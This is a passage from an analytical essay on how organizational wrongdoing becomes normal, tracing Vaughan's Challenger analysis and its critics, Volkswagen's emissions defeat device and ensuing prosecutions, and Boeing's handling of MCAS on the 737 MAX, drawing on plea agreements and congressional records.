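Vaughan also argued that punishing individuals leaves the causes in place, because whoever takes over the job faces the same targets and gaps in information. Fines can even make matters worse by adding to an organization's financial strain. At the end of her 1996 book, she warned that NASA was cutting budgets again and that few of the leaders who had lived through Challenger remained. On February 1, 2003, the shuttle Columbia disintegrated on its return to Earth, and Vaughan concluded that the causes of the Challenger accident had recurred. Columbia fits her claim that replacing people is not enough. It is weaker evidence that she predicted the accident, since she had given no date or technical cause and the shuttle was dangerous to begin with.

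Her remedies aimed to change the conditions in which people make decisions. Drawing on the legal scholar Christopher Stone, she suggested that regulators use legal settlements to change how information moves inside a company, for example by requiring internal reporting systems, installing government inspectors and protecting whistleblowers. Regulators could also require senior managers to match their goals to their resources, and hold them responsible for subordinates' violations even without proof that the managers ordered them. She wanted inspectors to visit more often because an outsider may notice what employees have stopped seeing, though she conceded that this might lead some employees to hide their conduct more carefully. She would keep sanctions available, mainly as a threat.

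Vaughan thought people should answer for the harm they cause, and that penalties can serve public accountability, restitution or retribution even when they deter nobody.

### Objections to clearing the managers

Before publishing her book, Vaughan sent the manuscript to the NASA and contractor staff she had interviewed. Only Boisjoly, who had argued hardest against the launch, rejected her interpretation. "You make us sound like puppets," he told her. The others' agreement gives her view limited support, because they included managers whom the Commission had blamed and the book largely cleared. Boisjoly had good reason to object, since he and his colleagues worked in the same culture as everyone else and still recommended against launching. Culture may explain why their argument came across badly, but Thiokol's senior managers still chose to overrule it.

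In *Amoral Management and the Normalisation of Deviance* (2023), Entwistle and Doering object that Vaughan says too little about managers and ends up exonerating them. They argue that managers shape harmful habits by deciding what to reward and what to ignore. Without ordering wrongdoing, a manager can encourage it by focusing on a narrow measure of performance, dividing responsibility until no one sees the whole, and cultivating loyalty to the organization. They call this "amoral management", meaning management that is silent about ethics. It differs from the amoral calculator's weighing of gains against penalties, although both can produce the same violations.

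Their example is Stafford Hospital in England, which became a national scandal in 2009 after reports of appalling care and a death rate well above expectations. The official inquiry concluded that its leaders had not consciously neglected patients. But witnesses described nurses falsifying records and managers misrepresenting the hospital's structures and procedures to regulators. Poor care may well have come to seem normal there, but people who falsify a record usually know that the true entry would look bad. Normalization could therefore explain the neglect but not why staff hid it.

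The criticism is only partly fair to Vaughan, who traced the pressure on the booster team to bargains NASA's leaders had made with Congress and the White House. But she thought those bargains, too, had seemed acceptable to the people who made them. She also called for accountability, yet it is hard to see who would be held accountable if no one at any level intended harm or broke a rule. One solution is to hold leaders responsible for the risks their targets create, whether or not they foresaw the result.

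NASA's conduct after the accident is also harder to describe as structural secrecy. The agency did not tell the Commission about the teleconference, and the hearings turned hostile once the members learned of it. That omission comes closer to concealment than anything Vaughan found in the years of booster decisions, and the team's belief that its seals were safe does not explain it.

### From accepted risk to knowing wrongdoing

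Vaughan claimed only that normalization may contribute to actual violations elsewhere. Some of her supporting evidence points to a different mechanism from the one at NASA. The price-fixing executives in Geis's study knew they were breaking the law but did not see themselves as deviant, because they were following industry norms. People like that can still fear being caught. For them q is above zero, and a likely enough penalty could deter them. Richard Quinney's 1963 study of pharmacists raises a similar possibility. He found that those who saw themselves mainly as businesspeople broke the rules more often than those who identified with their profession, but he had no evidence on how either group decided.

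In a 2003 paper on corruption in organizations, the management scholars Blake Ashforth and Vikas Anand proposed that knowing wrongdoing becomes normal through three processes. *Institutionalization* turns a corrupt act into a routine that people carry out with little thought. *Rationalization* supplies reasons why it is acceptable. *Socialization* teaches newcomers to take part. According to *Business As Usual*, a University of Arkansas article on their research, corruption needs all three to continue as a group practice. Without routine it remains a series of isolated acts, without excuses few people would join in, and without new recruits it ends when the original offenders leave.

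Anand illustrated the argument with a national pharmacy chain that was defrauding Medicare, the US health insurance program for older people. About 10% of the chain's claims came back unpaid because of Medicare's errors. An official had staff submit every tenth claim twice instead of disputing the unpaid ones. He told himself the company was taking only what it was owed. The practice continued long after he left, and the clerk entering the duplicates did not know the reason for them.

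A false claim hides the truth from the payer who relies on it, so this example extends normalization from accepted risk to concealment. It also suggests that deterrence depends on timing. The official knew he was sending Medicare duplicate claims and could have weighed the chance of being caught, while the clerk had no reason to consider it. A threat of punishment might have prevented the scheme at the start, but years later an auditor comparing claims would have been much more likely than a threat to end it. The university does not name the company, and the story illustrates the theory without testing it.

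Newcomers who notice something wrong come under pressure to accept it. According to the University of Arkansas, colleagues may blame their doubts on inexperience and praise corrupt behavior as loyal or "aggressive". If that fails, they may ridicule or ostracize a doubter until he leaves. The newcomer has to weigh a distant legal penalty against the immediate disapproval of coworkers.

Jenkins and Delbridge (2017), in *Trusted to Deceive*, observed these processes at a British call center they called VoiceTel, where receptionists answered calls for other businesses while pretending to sit in those businesses' offices. The researchers had come to study the quality of the work and learned of the lying during interviews. Of the 48 receptionists they interviewed, 30 discussed it. Many had felt uncomfortable at first, but they learned to justify the deception as good customer service and came to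 enjoy doing it well. The receptionists knew they were deceiving callers and still regarded it as a legitimate part of the job, so people can normalize a practice while remaining aware of the facts. But the deception was legal, so we can't tell from this case whether they would have continued under threat of a penalty.

Researchers disagree about where such practices begin. Aizawa (2019), in *Why Corruptions Become Normalized?*, reads Ashforth and Anand as describing corruption that starts with leaders, then becomes embedded and very difficult to stop. Entwistle and Doering report that the sociologist Donald Palmer criticized that assumption, arguing that wrongdoing often begins lower down and without careful calculation. Both levels contributed at VoiceTel, where the owners had built the business on deception and the receptionists refined it and taught it to new colleagues. A penalty that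 reaches leaders could prevent a practice they would start themselves, but when employees start one to cope with a target, leaders may learn of it only after it has become routine.

Both theories also have gaps. *Toxicity Normalization Cascade*, a later paper on how harmful conduct becomes normal, points out that Vaughan starts with the organization and does not explain the psychology of how individuals come to accept what they once saw as harmful. Ashforth and Anand explain what keeps corruption going better than they explain the conditions that produce it.

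Surveys of organizational culture have not filled these gaps. By 2026, researchers had linked misconduct to weak ethical and safety cultures and to workplaces that prize toughness and dominance. But many of their questionnaires combined trivial and serious acts. A scale that Muel Kaptein used in 2011 ran from dealing with disreputable suppliers to violating international labor or human rights. The surveys also generally did not measure whether the misconduct was intentional. An association between a poor culture and a high score could reflect people who knowingly falsified reports, people who had stopped noticing a problem, or both. Distinguishing between them requires evidence of what each person knew at the time and whether they tried to hide it. That evidence usually becomes available only when investigators obtain a company's internal records.

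## Volkswagen's engineers and the emissions software in the investigation records

In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused the German carmaker Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that cheated on emissions tests. In January 2017, the company agreed to plead guilty and, in its plea agreement with the US Department of Justice, accepted a 30-page statement of facts on who built the software, who approved it and how they hid it.

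To sell a model in the United States, a carmaker needs a certificate from the EPA, which requires showing that the model stays within limits on pollutants such as nitrogen oxides. Regulators measured emissions on a dynamometer, a set of rollers on which a car drives through a published sequence of speeds. Volkswagen's software recognized the sequence and switched the car into a mode that met the limits. On the road, the software reduced the emissions controls, and the cars sometimes emitted 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Under US regulations, such a function is a *defeat device*. The Volkswagen group sold about 585,000 cars with defeat devices in the United States between 2009 and 2015.

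The statement of facts is a confession that Volkswagen negotiated and promised not to contradict, but the employees it describes were not party to the agreement. It identifies six of them only as Supervisors A to F, defining "supervisors" as senior employees below the Management Board, which runs the group. Both sides acknowledged that they had left out some of what they knew and that the investigation of individuals was continuing. The document is therefore good evidence of what the engineers and their supervisors did, but almost no evidence either way about the board.

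### An engine that could not meet every demand

By 2006, selling diesels in the United States was an important goal for Volkswagen. Its engineers were designing a 2.0-liter engine for that market in a project they called US'07, after the year in which stricter limits on nitrogen oxides would take full effect. The project's supervisors realized they could not design a diesel that both met the limits and attracted enough American customers.

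The obstacle was commercial as well as technical. Engineers at Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, faced a similar choice with a larger 3.0-liter engine, which cleaned its exhaust by injecting a urea solution. Injecting enough on the road would have required a bigger tank, which would have shrunk the trunk, and more frequent servicing. Audi's engineers kept the trunk space and programmed the car to inject less outside emissions tests. They could presumably have met the legal limit if the company had accepted a smaller trunk and more frequent servicing.

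Some Volkswagen engineers objected early to the emissions software. The idea for the 2.0-liter software came from Audi, and engineers called it the "acoustic function". On May 17, 2006, one of them emailed colleagues that the function was pure cycle-beating, meaning it was there to detect and defeat a test, and that they absolutely could not use it in that form for US'07. That fall, lower-level engineers, supported by their own supervisors, took their objections to Supervisor B, who headed engine development for the Volkswagen brand. At a meeting in November, employees explained to him what the software did and why. Supervisor B told them to continue and, in the Justice Department's paraphrase, not to get caught.

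The dispute resumed a year later, on October 5, 2007, after months of technical trouble. The team responsible for meeting US emissions standards argued over the project at a meeting chaired by Supervisor C, who had replaced Supervisor B. Supervisor C let the project go ahead, knowing that the cars could pass the tests only with the software. Six weeks later he emailed colleagues three photographs of himself with the governor of California, taken at an event where he had promoted the cars as "green diesel".

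Volkswagen's engineers got their objection to Supervisor B, the head of engine development, without it being weakened along the way, as engineers' doubts had been in NASA's reviews. He understood from it that someone might catch them, and he told the engineers not to get caught. This was a crude use of Becker's rule, since he kept the gain and tried to lower p, the chance of punishment.

### Supervisors who inherited the software

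The first cars went on sale for model year 2009. By 2012, hardware in some of them was failing. Engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on the road and straining an exhaust system they had not designed for long use in that mode.

In July 2012 the engineers explained the problem to Supervisor A, who had joined Volkswagen the previous October to run engine development for the brand, and separately to Supervisor E in quality management and product safety. They used a document to show how the software worked, and each supervisor told them to destroy the document.

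The engineers then fixed the fault by changing the software so that cars started in street mode and switched to test mode only when it detected a test. To detect tests more accurately, they added a check on whether the steering wheel was being turned, since nobody turns it on a dynamometer. Some employees again expressed concern and asked Supervisor A for a decision, and in April 2013 he approved the change. Volkswagen installed the new software in new cars and, during maintenance, in cars that customers already owned. Employees told customers and regulators that the update would improve the cars.

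An engineer who asks a superior to decide may be protesting or protecting himself. If he suspects that a function is illegal and gets his boss's approval, he can keep working and blame the boss later. In 2006, 2007 and 2013, Volkswagen employees took their disagreement over the software to the head of engine development, and each time he authorized it. The statement of facts mentions nobody who then went to the Management Board or, before August 2015, to a regulator.

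### Eighteen months of false answers

The official tests did not detect the software because regulators always used the same published sequences. Researchers at West Virginia University avoided this problem by driving the cars on ordinary roads, in a study commissioned by a nonprofit group, the International Council on Clean Transportation. In March 2014, Volkswagen employees learned that two of the three cars tested on the road, both with Volkswagen's 2.0-liter engine, had emitted up to about 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The state regulator, the California Air Resources Board (CARB), began to ask why the emissions were so high.

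Engineers formed a task force to draft answers. Supervisors A, D and E, among others, decided to hide the software while appearing to cooperate. (Supervisor D had taken over the brand's engine development in October 2013.) In October 2014, employees told CARB that driving patterns and technical problems explained the difference. They and their colleagues kept offering explanations and repairs into the following summer, while CARB's questions became more detailed.

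The supervisors knew that the company faced a large penalty. On April 28, 2014, members of the task force gave Supervisor E a presentation on what discovery could cost Volkswagen, including substantial fines for each vehicle. But for a company that has already sold the cars, a fine can be a reason to keep quiet. Let F be the fine for those cars, G the extra penalty for lying about them, and p the chance that regulators discover the truth anyway. Confessing costs F for certain. Lying costs p × (F + G) on average, which is less than F whenever

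G < F × (1 − p) / p

If the chance of discovery is 50%, lying has a higher expected cost than confessing only when the penalty for lying exceeds the fine for the cars. If the chance is 80%, the penalty must exceed a quarter of that fine. Silence also let Volkswagen keep selling diesels. Nobody knows whether the supervisors did such a calculation or what odds they would have used. They also had their own positions to consider, since a confession would have exposed what Supervisors A and E had done in 2012.

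Regulators eventually threatened not to certify the 2016 models. Refusing certification would have stopped sales almost at once, unlike a fine at some uncertain date. Even so, Supervisors A and D approved a script for a meeting with CARB on August 19, 2015, that concealed the device in the hope of winning approval. One employee disobeyed and told CARB that certain cars treated their emissions differently on a dynamometer. Two weeks later, Supervisor D admitted that Volkswagen had installed a defeat device, but falsely implied that he had not known about it before.

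Audi's denials lasted longer. In March 2015 its employees assured CARB that the 3.0-liter cars did not share the problem, and CARB approved the 2016 models the next day. On November 2, more than six weeks after the scandal became public, Volkswagen denied having installed forbidden software in those engines. Audi conceded on November 19 that the engines had a defeat device. Regulators were by then examining every Volkswagen diesel and would probably have disproved the denial. Either someone still thought it worth the risk, or the people who issued it did not know it was false.

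### Deleting the evidence

As Volkswagen prepared to confess, lawyers at its American subsidiary drafted an order to preserve documents. An in-house lawyer at the company's headquarters in Wolfsburg, Germany, told engineers that a similar order was imminent there and that they should check their documents. Several took this as advice to delete files before the order arrived. About 40 Volkswagen and Audi employees deleted thousands of documents, and at least two asked counterparts at an engineering contractor to do the same. Supervisor A obtained a hard drive containing supervisors' emails, including his own, and later asked his assistant to throw it away. Volkswagen later recovered many of the deleted files.

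According to the statement of facts, employees deleted files to protect both the company and themselves. The deletions are weaker evidence of how they saw their work in earlier years, because by late August 2015 the engineers knew that trouble was coming, and a person may destroy a file that seemed ordinary when he wrote it. The July 2012 order to destroy a document is stronger evidence, because the supervisors had just heard what the software was for and the road tests that prompted the regulators' questions were still unpublished.

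### Growth targets and fear

Supervisor B approved the software two months before Martin Winterkorn became Volkswagen's chief executive in January 2007, so Winterkorn's sales targets cannot explain the original decision. Many explanations of the scandal nevertheless start with Winterkorn, who set out to make Volkswagen the world's largest carmaker by 2018, with sales of more than 10 million vehicles a year. The Volkswagen brand was supposed to more than triple its American sales, and diesels were an important part of the plan. These targets may help explain why Supervisor B's successors kept the software.

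On December 10, 2015, Hans Dieter Pötsch, chairman of Volkswagen's supervisory board, gave the company's explanation. He blamed misconduct by individuals, weak procedures, and an attitude in some parts of the company that tolerated rule-breaking. In his account, the trouble began with a 2005 decision to promote diesels heavily in the United States, after which engineers found no legal way to meet the emissions limits within their time and budget. Volkswagen did not make full use of better technology for reducing nitrogen oxides when it became available.

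A company under investigation has good reason to confine the blame to individuals and "some areas". The admission about later technology is more credible because it doesn't help the company. It suggests that production pressure better explains why Volkswagen adopted the software in 2006 than why it kept using it. Replacing the software later would have cost money and might have led someone to ask why the old cars needed it.

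Accounts of fear under Winterkorn mostly appeared after the scandal broke. A former executive told Reuters in October 2015 that an encounter with him made the pulse quicken. Bernd Osterloh, head of the works council that represents Volkswagen's employees, wrote to staff that the company needed a climate where people could raise problems with superiors instead of hiding them. Recollections of a disgraced boss are imperfect evidence, but Osterloh's complaint is consistent with the company's use of an illegal device for years.

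The idea that fear kept engineers silent fits less well with the meetings described in the plea agreement. Engineers repeatedly brought bad news to their superiors, and some plainly objected. Fear may better explain why they then did as they were told. It may also explain why the heads of engine development did not report the problem to the board, if they did not. Studying one company cannot separate the effect of a target from the character of the managers who pursued it, which is one reason researchers have turned to experiments.

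### Who was punished

Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion penalty, according to the US Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty in Connection with Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions Tests*. Individual prosecutions took much longer and had uneven results.

| Person | Position | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| James Liang | Engineer in diesel development | 40 months in prison (US, 2017) |
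| Oliver Schmidt | Head of the US environment and engineering office, 2012–2015 | 7 years in prison (US, 2017) |
| Rupert Stadler | Chief executive of Audi | Suspended sentence and €1.1 million fine (Germany, 2023) |
| Jens Hadler | Head of diesel-engine development, 2007–2011 | 4 years 6 months in prison (Germany, 2025; under appeal) |
| Hanno Jelden | Head of drive electronics | 2 years 7 months in prison (Germany, 2025; under appeal) |
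| A former department head | Volkswagen | 1 year 10 months, suspended (Germany, 2025; under appeal) |
| Heinz-Jakob Neusser | Head of development, Volkswagen brand | 1 year 3 months, suspended (Germany, 2025; under appeal) |
| Martin Winterkorn | Chief executive of the group | No verdict |

American prosecutors also indicted Neusser and Hadler, but Automotive Fleet reported that the authorities believed they were in Germany, which does not extradite its citizens to the United States. Their posts and dates in that report match those of Supervisors A and C. A manager's risk of imprisonment in the United States therefore depended heavily on where he was. Schmidt, who joined the US office years after the software went into production, received a longer sentence than anyone else in the table.

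The Braunschweig Regional Court convicted four men in May 2025 after nearly four years of hearings. It found that each had taken part in organized fraud from the time he learned of the software. The judges put the damage to drivers at €2.1 billion but did not hold all four men responsible for the full amount. According to Bloomberg Law's *Four Ex-VW Managers Convicted in Germany Over Diesel Scandal* (2025), Hadler's sentence related to more than 2 million cars and Jelden's to nearly 3 million.

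Neusser was the most senior of the four and received the shortest sentence, as AFP's *Four Ex-VW Managers Found Guilty Over 'Dieselgate'* (2025) also reported. The former department head, reportedly the first Volkswagen employee to admit the fraud to US authorities, received a longer one. This might be because they were involved over different periods, but it would give little encouragement to an employee deciding whether to speak up. All four call themselves scapegoats and have appealed. *Prozess zum VW-Dieselskandal verzögert*, a November 2026 report in the German newspaper Ostfriesen-Zeitung, gave no expected date for a ruling.

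Those verdicts came more than 18 years after Supervisor B told engineers to continue. A manager who discounts the future at 10% a year, as in the earlier example, would weigh a loss 18 years away at less than a fifth of its size. He could also reasonably hope that the loss would be small or never come. In a fourth Braunschweig case, prosecutors accused 11 people but dropped the charges against eight in return for payments. The Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *VW-Dieselskandal* (2026) reports that one of the eight, a former head of the American subsidiary, paid €48,500. Prosecutors also had 34 cases of alleged false testimony connected with the affair.

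Volkswagen owned half of the engineering contractor "Company A" and was its largest customer, so the contractor's staff were poorly placed to refuse the work. Company A was apparently IAV. The US Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* with IAV set a fine of $35 million. Prosecutors calculated that even a conservative reading of the sentencing guidelines called for at least $58 million, but they accepted that IAV could not pay that much. Coffee called this limit on fines the deterrence trap, and here it reduced the fine for a company that prosecutors considered a minor participant.

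### Who decided, and what routine explains

The Volkswagen supervisors who approved the software knew that the cars broke the law, heard colleagues object, and ordered the destruction of a document that explained how. They saw q, their chance of being punished, as above zero. Commentators often cite Volkswagen as an example of the normalization of deviance, but the label does not fit these supervisors as it fits Vaughan's booster engineers, who believed that their seals were safe to fly and signed papers that recorded the damage.

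Routine better explains how long the cheating lasted. Volkswagen had to certify its cars again for each model year, and with its applications it sent the EPA a signed assurance that, to the best of its information and belief, the emissions equipment met the rules. Each imported car also carried a label stating that it complied. Many of the people who handled this paperwork presumably knew nothing about the cheating, like the pharmacy clerk who entered duplicate Medicare claims without knowing why. Institutionalization, one of Ashforth and Anand's three processes, describes their role well.

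It only partly describes the supervisors who came later. Supervisor A arrived when the software was already in several model years' worth of cars. In 2006, Supervisor B could have abandoned it, though the car would have been late or less attractive. By 2012, an honest successor would have had to halt sales and expose his predecessors' offense, whereas he could continue the scheme by keeping quiet and approving an occasional update. Supervisor A still knew what he was approving, so a personal threat could have influenced him, but it would have had to outweigh much worse consequences of honesty than Supervisor B had faced.

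The fifth and last major Braunschweig trial, which opened on November 24, 2026, against six former managers and employees, may reveal more about people in this position. According to the Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Abschließender VW-Dieselprozess in Braunschweig begonnen*, prosecutors accuse them of, among other things, knowing about the device and failing in their duty to stop Volkswagen from making and selling the cars. The court has scheduled hearings until December 2028. Less is known about the engineers who objected in 2006 and then stayed. They may have persuaded themselves that the software was acceptable, or decided that they were no longer responsible for it.

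The middle-manager account fits the evidence better than normalization does, but the fit is awkward. From 2013, Supervisor A was in charge of about 10,000 people, and the software served one of the company's strategic goals. The account also assumes that the managers deceived their superiors, which no court has settled. If the Management Board knew nothing, a group of senior employees hid the cheating from both the board and regulators. But if some board members knew, their silence from then on fits the top-down account.

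Stadler, who sat on the Management Board as head of Audi, was convicted. He was sentenced after admitting his role in the scandal, according to Mexico Business News' *Ex-Volkswagen Execs Sentenced for Dieselgate Fraud in Germany*. But he admitted failing to stop sales of rigged cars after the scandal broke, so his admission does not show that the board approved the software.

The evidence about Winterkorn remains in dispute. In an indictment made public in 2018, American prosecutors alleged that employees told him of the cheating in May 2014 and again in July 2015, and that he agreed to keep hiding it. Volkswagen had acknowledged in 2016 that staff put a memo about the road tests in his weekend mail in May 2014, but said it had no record of whether he read it. It also said that employees discussed the diesel problem in his presence on July 27, 2015, though it was unclear whether they understood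 at the time that the software was illegal. In 2021 the company's supervisory board concluded that he had breached his duty of care by failing to clear the matter up promptly from that date, which is a different accusation from ordering concealment.

Winterkorn's own trial in Braunschweig began in September 2024, and he denied all criminal responsibility. The court interrupted it after a few days because he had an accident, and later provisionally discontinued the case because he was unfit to stand trial. In November 2026 it was still unclear whether the trial would ever resume. Even if the American indictment is right, he learned of the software more than seven years after Supervisor B approved it. In that case, the threat of a larger fine on the company could have influenced his choice only during the last 16 months of concealment, unless it had persuaded him years earlier to check how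 the engine department was passing its tests.

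## Schedule pressure and withheld information at Boeing in the investigation records

Boeing employees who played down MCAS, flight-control software on the 737 MAX airliner, had less reason to think they were breaking the law than Volkswagen's engineers, who knew their software was illegal. Boeing has argued that no rule required it to share some of the most important facts. MCAS played a critical part in two crashes that killed 346 people. Lion Air lost a MAX in October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines lost another the following March.

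The main public record of Boeing's decisions is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation, drawing on about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen interviews. They harshly criticized both Boeing and its regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The internal emails they quote are better evidence than their conclusions.

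### What MCAS did

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing mounted them higher and farther forward on the wings. When the nose was already high, engine thrust could push it higher and risk a stall, in which the wings lose lift. MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal stabilizer, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down. MCAS relied on only one of the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On both flights that sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS kept pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times.

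Most MAX pilots had never heard of MCAS. In March 2016 Boeing gave the software more power to move the stabilizer at low speeds. Hours later, it asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' operations manual. The FAA officials who approved this did not learn of the redesign until after the Lion Air crash. The committee could not establish whether anyone at Boeing had coordinated the redesign and the request.

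In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and he judged the outcome "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Engineers repeated the finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. Boeing told the committee that it had no record of giving those documents to the FAA and had not been required to. But the FAA needed the result regardless, because it was relying on pilots to react quickly.

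### The promise of no simulator training

In 2011 Boeing was losing ground to the A320neo, a more fuel-efficient airliner from its rival Airbus. Boeing believed it had no time to design a new plane, so it updated the 737 and named the new version the 737 MAX. It told airlines that pilots of the previous version, the 737 NG, could switch to the MAX after a short computer-based course, known as Level B training, with no time in a simulator. This was valuable to airlines, which had few simulators. Even in January 2020, American Airlines had one MAX simulator for its 4,200 737 pilots.

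In a December 2011 contract with Southwest Airlines, the MAX's first US customer, Boeing agreed to give up at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest eventually had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so Boeing stood to lose between $200 million and nearly $400 million. The credit-rating agency Moody's estimated that Boeing made $12 million to $15 million on each MAX, and at its peak the company built 52 a month, so even the larger loss equaled less than three weeks' profit from the program. But Boeing had made the same promise about training to its other customers. Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX program, told the committee that breaking it would have delayed the plane's entry into service and required Boeing to compensate airlines in some way.

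The contract worked like a fine on disclosure. If Boeing disclosed a fact that led the FAA to require simulator training, it would almost certainly lose money soon, whereas a penalty for concealing that fact was distant and might never come. In Becker's terms, the contract raised B, the gain from silence, before anyone had designed MCAS.

Boeing announced in July 2014 that 737 NG pilots would not need a simulator course to fly the 737 MAX, two years before the FAA decided. The FAA's specialists in Seattle objected. In May 2015 they listed six new systems on the plane that might call for more training, but MCAS was not among them. The FAA provisionally accepted Level B training in August 2016.

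Leverkuhn and Michael Teal, the program's chief project engineer, both defended the goal on safety grounds, arguing that a pilot who flies an NG in the morning and a MAX in the afternoon should not have to remember which plane he is in. That supports making the two planes behave alike, but it is a poor reason to leave pilots unaware of a difference that remains.

### What program leaders decided

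Leverkuhn had clocks put up in the conference room where senior managers held their reviews. They counted down to the MAX's first power-up and first flight. He called them an "excitement generator" and acknowledged that they also reminded people of the schedule. The clocks prove little, since every large engineering project has deadlines, though the House committee emphasized them.

The program's spending decisions are better evidence. In 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours from the MAX's avionics regression testing, which checks that changes to the electronics have not broken existing functions. It also considered cutting 8,000 hours of engineering simulator work. After the first flight in January 2016, Boeing rewarded Teal with restricted stock options for keeping to the schedule. Unlike a fine on the company, this reward went directly to the person responsible.

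Leaders also rejected a safety feature called synthetic airspeed. Airliners measure airspeed with small tubes on the nose, and if the tubes fail, pilots can lose control. Synthetic airspeed estimates the speed from other data, including satellite positioning and the angle of attack, so it can also reveal a faulty angle-of-attack sensor. Boeing had already fitted it to the larger 787. In February 2013 a technical pilot warned that making it standard on the MAX would probably jeopardize Level B training, because pilots would have to learn a very different emergency checklist. Boeing engineers nevertheless recommended it in an internal document in March 2014.

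According to an engineer's internal complaint, reported by the *Seattle Times*, staff raised the idea with managers three times, and Teal finally rejected it because of cost and training. The committee's findings include a damning remark from the same dispute. An engineer recalled a manager telling him in 2015 that people would have to die before Boeing changed anything. The only source for the quotation is one person's memory five years later. It is also unclear whether the feature would have saved either plane. It might have given the Lion Air crew another clue, but the Ethiopian crew identified the problem correctly and still crashed. Rejecting a feature is not concealment, but the episode shows that the training goal overrode engineers' advice at the top of the program.

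Leverkuhn and Teal also approved the more powerful version of MCAS in March 2016. Teal told the committee that he had not known at the time that it relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had reacted so slowly. He had trusted the engineers, none of whom formally reported to him. This resembles the structural secrecy that kept NASA's senior officials from seeing how uncertain the booster engineers were. But in May 2013 Teal had emailed senior colleagues a list of risks to the program, including the effect that adding MCAS might have on the training goal. He told the committee that he did not recall this. If his account is right, the chief engineer had heard about the commercial risk of MCAS but not the safety risk.

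### What engineers and pilots left unsaid

In May 2013, a group of Boeing employees met to discuss what to call MCAS. They worried that if they emphasized it as a new function, the FAA might require more certification work and training. They agreed to keep using the name inside the company but to describe the software to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system. According to an entry in the company's tracking database, every new "buzzword" meant new manuals and training, and therefore cost.

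No senior official attended the meeting, and Teal said he had been unaware of it. The Boeing employees intended the FAA to notice less, but they recorded their plan and its purpose in an official database, so they probably did not think it improper. Volkswagen's supervisors, by contrast, ordered colleagues to destroy a document that explained their software.

Boeing's lawyers replied in September 2020 that employees had repeatedly told the FAA about MCAS by name and had called it new. The committee accepted that Boeing had not hidden the software's existence, and MCAS is technically part of Speed Trim, so the dispute is over how Boeing presented it. An international team of regulators found that information about MCAS had reached the FAA in fragments, through groups that did not talk to each other, so nobody there could easily grasp what it did. The FAA's own poor communication caused some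 of that fragmentation. The FAA may therefore have been misled partly by design and partly by accident, and the emails do not show how much each contributed.

Other engineers raised doubts but did not pursue them. One asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. After a test flight in June 2016, another asked whether its repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague replied that he did not think so, although a pilot fighting the software could end up with the plane badly out of trim. That is roughly what happened on both fatal flights. These exchanges look like the booster engineers' errors at NASA, because people discussed the danger openly and misjudged it.

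Mark Forkner, the 737's chief technical pilot, dealt with the FAA over training. In December 2014 he told a colleague that if Boeing lost Level B training, the blame would fall "squarely on my shoulders". He later asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the manual, writing that the software operated only far outside normal flight. In 2017, even after the FAA had agreed to Level B, he talked foreign airlines out of buying simulator training. Lion Air was one of the airlines that had asked about it. He boasted in a message that he was saving the company a "sick amount" of money.

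Forkner resembles Coffee's pressured manager, except that Coffee's manager hides a failure from headquarters, while Forkner was delivering what headquarters wanted. Leverkuhn and Teal, who did not supervise him, said they knew nothing about how he persuaded airlines. Boeing gave his team an award in September 2016 for its work on the training requirement. When the messages became public in 2020, the company condemned them and placed three of his former coworkers on leave, including at least one who had shared the award.

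The case that best fits the ordinary meaning of concealment involved an alert that was supposed to tell MAX pilots when the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. In August 2017 Boeing found that the alert did not work on more than 80% of the planes, because its software depended on an optional display that most airlines had not bought. Staff decided to postpone the repair until 2020. They drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it, and by the time of the Lion Air crash Boeing had knowingly delivered about 200 planes with the fault. A manual it supplied to Lion Air in August 2018 still described the alert as working. Boeing did not consider the alert critical to safety, which may be why nobody hurried. The FAA's acting head later wrote that the alert had to work on every plane because it was part of the approved design.

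### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

A Boeing employee whose job was to represent the FAA agreed to postpone the repair. The FAA has too few engineers to check every part of an airliner, so it delegates much of the work to the manufacturer's staff. These employees, called authorized representatives at Boeing, judge whether designs meet federal rules. In that role they are supposed to put the FAA's interests ahead of Boeing's, though Boeing still pays them. AI labs have a similar conflict because they largely assess the safety of their own models.

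The House committee documented four cases in which representatives had important information about the MAX and apparently did not tell the FAA. One representative agreed to the plan to describe MCAS as part of Speed Trim, and at least four knew of the 10-second test. The committee conceded that the representatives did not break FAA rules in every case. A representative who interprets his duties narrowly can therefore withhold such information without fearing a penalty, and his employer has reason to prefer that interpretation.

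In November 2016 Boeing surveyed its representatives about "undue pressure", meaning pressure that interferes with their work for the FAA. More than 520 people took part, and a whistleblower later gave the results to the committee. Of those who responded, 39% said they had experienced such pressure, and 80% of that group had experienced it more than once. The survey also found that 29% were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, pointed out to Congress that 97% understood how to report undue pressure, but people can know the procedure and still not be safe using it.

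The survey is useful because Boeing ran it for its own purposes, two years before the first crash. But people who feel pressured may be more likely to answer, and the committee did not give a response rate. The figures also do not measure how many gave in to the pressure. The 39% would include both an engineer who refused to sign an inadequate test report and one who signed it.

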